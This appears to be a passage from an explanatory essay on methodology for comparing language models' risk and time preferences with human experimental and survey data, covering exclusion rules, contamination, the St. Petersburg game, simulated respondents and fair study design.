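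It makes more sense to count the model as one participant and report where it falls among the human participants. A result such as "more patient than 80% of the sample" is easy to understand and does not depend on how many times the experimenter queried the model. Testing several models adds participants, but effectively fewer than the number of models, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

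### Who gets dropped

Most experiments produce some nonsensical answers, and researchers often apply stricter rules to them when the subjects are models. Ross and colleagues' competence test excluded six of nine models, while Holt and Laury kept all 28 people who switched back and forth on their price list. Comparing only the models that pass such a test with a full human sample makes models look more consistent than they are.

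An exclusion rule can also favour the finding a study reports. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* dropped 18 models because they could not calculate the expected value of the gamble. It then found that most of the remaining 28 followed expected value closely when the rules changed. This result holds for those 28, but the screening had removed the models least able to follow expected value. As far as the paper reports, the human studies behind its benchmark did not exclude people who were bad at arithmetic.

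Combining repeated answers can have a similar effect. If a model chooses the safe option 70% of the time, the majority answer from three runs will be safe 78% of the time. At 90%, the figure rises to 97%. If people answer each question only once, the procedure reduces choice noise in the model's answers but not in the human data.

The fairest approach is to set one exclusion rule for humans and models before collecting any data. For example, an experimenter might exclude any person or model that chooses the smaller of two payments due on the same day. The share that fails is itself a result, so the paper should report it along with the estimates before and after exclusion.

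### Tasks the model may have read

Price lists, like Allais's lotteries, may be familiar to a model from its training data. Holt and Laury published their list in 2002, so a model may repeat the published results instead of showing a tendency of its own.

There is little direct evidence on how much this affects money choices, and the closest comes from a different task. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with 45,983 answers that leading economists had given to 885 statements about economic questions. The models usually agreed with the consensus, but this depended on how densely the training data covered the subject. They did badly on statements where the experts disagreed, and Gürdal and Torul found that this, rather than the age of the statements, explained why the models did worse on recent ones. The decline is therefore not clear evidence of memorisation.

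A model trained on text about an experiment won't necessarily answer as people did. GPT-4o gave expected-value answers to the 1992 prospect-theory lotteries, which suggests that a model can learn the correct calculation better than the usual human mistake.

The simplest way to keep a model from recognising a published list is to change the amounts. Multiplying every prize in the Holt-Laury list by 1.7 removes familiar amounts such as $3.85 but leaves the predicted switching row unchanged for anyone with constant relative risk aversion. A model that switches at row 5 on the original list and at row 8 on the new one has probably recognised the original, unless it is unusually sensitive to stakes. Smaller shifts could come from rounding or choice noise. People should also answer the new list, so that the human benchmark is based on the same amounts.

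### The same bid for different reasons

Even a good match on new amounts would not show that a model arrives at its answers the way people do. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, from June 2026, tests this with the St. Petersburg game. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles each time the coin lands tails. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite, yet people typically offer only a small sum to play.

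The study asked 28 models, released between late 2024 and April 2026, for the most they would pay. Most had to answer without reasoning. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median across models was $10. When the temperature was 0, 25 models did so, and the median was $20. Based on these bids alone, most of the models were about as cautious as people.

The researchers then capped the game at 20 flips, with a prize of $1,048,576 if all of them were tails. The expected value of this version is $21, with $1 from each of the 20 flips and $1 from the all-tails prize. At the higher temperature, the study classified 26 of the 28 models as "computationally rational" in this version, mainly because they bid exactly $21.

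A cap can never make the game better. It affects the payout only if the first 20 flips are all tails, and in that case the original game would have paid at least twice as much. A model that offers $10 for the original and $21 for the capped version is therefore willing to pay more for a worse gamble, which no utility function that rises with money can explain. The median bid for the original game was $10, so many of the models must have done this. The most likely reason is that they recalled a sensible-sounding bid for the famous game and calculated one for the unfamiliar game, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

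Three other changes gave a more mixed picture:

- **Repeated play.** The model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half of the models bid $100 per game, the most they could afford.
- **Wealth.** The model had either $100 or $10,000. The researchers expected a human-like chooser to bid more when richer but keep something back. Only 5 of the 28 fitted this description, while 13 were willing to bid everything they had or more.
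- **Occupation.** The model played as a sorter of farm produce, a nurse or a computing manager. Bids rose steadily with the income of the job in only four models at a temperature of 0 and six at 0.7.

Telling the models to imagine being human helped a little. Across the four changes, it raised the number of human-like responses from 13 to 27 out of 112 at a temperature of 0, but 73 responses stayed in the same category. When asked for the expected value first, most models (23 at both temperatures) still made finite bids, so a model can give an infinite expected value for the game and then bid $10.

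The study is better evidence of inconsistency than of a difference from people. No people answered the same prompts, so its definition of "human-like" comes from earlier research. Under that definition, the bid for the capped game must be lower than the bid for the original. But the cap matters only about once in a million games, so a sensible person might well offer $10 for both, which would not count as human-like. Bidding more for the capped game is harder to justify by any standard.

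### Simulated respondents in four cities

When researchers use models as stand-ins for survey participants, the simulated answers should match people's on average and also vary with age, income and place as people's do. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested this with existing surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models answer the same lottery questions. The table shows the average risk-aversion coefficient γ.

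| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more risk averse than the people in every comparison, and so was o1-mini except in Hong Kong, where it was less risk averse. Some of the gaps are large. For example, one gamble in Sydney offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50. This gamble is worth a certain 7.33 to someone with the human coefficient, 5.60 with o1-mini's and 1.72 with GPT-4o's. The gap in Nanjing is much smaller. The survey there used Holt and Laury's prizes, for which the human coefficient implies four safe choices and both models' coefficients imply five.

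GPT-4o's coefficients for Sydney and Hong Kong are also less precise than they look. The nine questions in those two cities offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and anyone with a γ above about 1.36 would always take the sure amount, apart from noise. Both estimates are above that limit. The simulated respondents were therefore extremely cautious, but their answers hardly distinguish a γ of 1.4 from one of 3.

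Song and colleagues conclude that o1-mini is the better simulator because its coefficients are generally closer to the human ones. But GPT-4o's answers put the four cities in the same order as the human data, from Hong Kong (most cautious) to Nanjing (least), while o1-mini's put Dhaka first and Hong Kong third. This isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers reflect anything about the cities themselves, because the lotteries also differed. Hong Kong used the Sydney amounts multiplied by 100, and the other two cities each had their own price list. Giving simulated people from all four cities the same lotteries would show whether the city itself made any difference.

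The prompt may explain part of the results. It included instructions to pay particular attention to differences in expected value, which should push the models towards risk neutrality, but also not to write out any reasoning. GPT-4o therefore had little chance to do the arithmetic, while o1-mini reasons privately before it answers. This difference would be consistent with o1-mini's lower coefficients, including the one in Hong Kong that fell below the human figure.

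Translating a prompt into the respondents' own language does not always make a simulation more faithful. Translating it into Chinese moved every coefficient for Hong Kong and Nanjing further from the human one, and GPT-4o's for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. Song and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned mainly from English text.

The simulated coefficients also had a similar, roughly bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the human distributions differed between cities and sometimes had almost two peaks. Song and colleagues calculated each coefficient from a person's age, gender, education and income, so two people with the same four traits get the same coefficient even if one gambled every time and the other never did. The spread of the coefficients therefore shows only how strongly these traits predict choices, not how much people with the same traits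 differ.

### A simulated global survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* ran a much larger test, simulating about 70,000 participants in the survey by Falk and colleagues across 74 countries and 42 languages. Each prompt described one real participant by age, gender, region and self-rated cognitive skills, and asked for that person's answers about risk, patience, trust and other preferences. The patience questions offered a choice between a sum today and a larger one in 12 months, assuming no inflation. The preprint compares eight sets of simulated answers from models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the best available.

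The simulated answers were only weakly related to the real ones. When one simulated participant scored a point higher than another on a preference, the real participant scored about 0.09 points higher on average. Controlling for age, gender and cognitive skills reduced this difference to about 0.02 points. Most of the models' success therefore came from patterns linked to these three traits, such as young men's tendency to take more risks. An ordinary regression on the same traits could easily have captured that much.

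The models reproduced many differences between groups. They agreed with the human data in 77% of comparisons by gender, age or cognitive skills, where agreement means that both showed a difference in the same direction or neither showed a clear one. For cultural differences between countries, agreement was only 50%. The ranking of countries was also unreliable, even after averaging over thousands of simulated people, because averaging removes only random errors and these errors were shared by everyone the model simulated in a country.

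A simulated survey can do very well on a standard check of reliability and still rank the countries wrongly. When the researchers split each country's simulated participants into two random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.992, slightly above the 0.984 for real people.

The survey data are public, and papers have discussed the country rankings for years, yet the models did not reproduce them well. This is some evidence against simple contamination, in which models repeat results from their training data. Accuracy was higher for richer countries with better digital infrastructure, but was not related to population or the number of internet users. The preprint concludes that simulated respondents cannot replace representative surveys or support policy evaluation, though they may help researchers form hypotheses and check a study's design.

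### The case for simulation

Some supporters of simulation see uses for it other than replacing surveys. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that models trained on human writing are implicit models of people, which it calls *Homo silicus*. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who maximises utility, without believing that such people exist. They could use a language model in the same way, by giving it money, information and preferences and seeing what it does. Such a simulation can be useful even if its numbers are wrong, for example by revealing that participants are likely to misread a question.

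Models might also help researchers study groups they seldom reach, since fieldwork in remote communities is slow and expensive. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja simulated members of societies outside the Western, educated and rich groups that supply most experimental subjects, and ran classic experiments on them. But the simulated global survey was least accurate for poorer countries, so the method may be least reliable for the groups researchers most want to simulate.

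The most encouraging recent result comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer model on a different kind of choice. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model and the people also placed similar values on several features of a life.

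A model can match people's answers more often than another person does just by naming the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. A model that always picks that life will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while a second person will match only 58% of the time, because the second person is sometimes in the minority. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.4 is good at identifying the popular answer, which is valuable for someone who wants to know what most people prefer, but not that it can simulate people in the minority.

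On this evidence, how useful a simulation is depends mostly on what the researcher wants to estimate. Researchers can reasonably simulate average preferences over familiar things, especially with a current model and some human answers to check against. It is much riskier to use a simulation to estimate the share of a population that would refuse a particular investment, or the difference in patience between two countries.

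### Designing a fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model is as patient as adults in one country. It could recruit 300 people and write about 40 sooner-or-later questions with amounts that appear in no published study, such as $87 today or $96 in seven months. The people and the model would see the same wording, with no payment for either and no persona for the model. Each question would appear on its own, with its two options shown in both orders. The survey would also include a few lotteries to measure the curvature of utility in the same participants.

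The team would settle the exclusion rule and the estimator before collecting answers, then fit the same equation to each person and to the model, and publish both the uncorrected and corrected rates. Repeating the survey with some participants two weeks later would show how much of the variation between people lasts. With 300 people, the model's position in the human distribution would have a margin of error of at most six percentage points, not counting the uncertainty in the model's own rate.

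The team would learn more by changing one feature of the questions for both the people and the model, then comparing how their answers change. It could multiply the amounts by ten, which usually makes people more patient, or delay both payment dates by a year. A model whose discount rate matches the human average but rises when the amounts increase would be a poor guide to how people would respond to a new savings scheme.

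If the purpose is to simulate individuals, the team should add a version in which the model answers as each of the 300 people. The team should also fit a simple equation that predicts answers from age, gender and education, using half of the people, and test it on the other half. Unless the model predicts the answers of that second group better than the equation does, there is little reason to pay for the queries.
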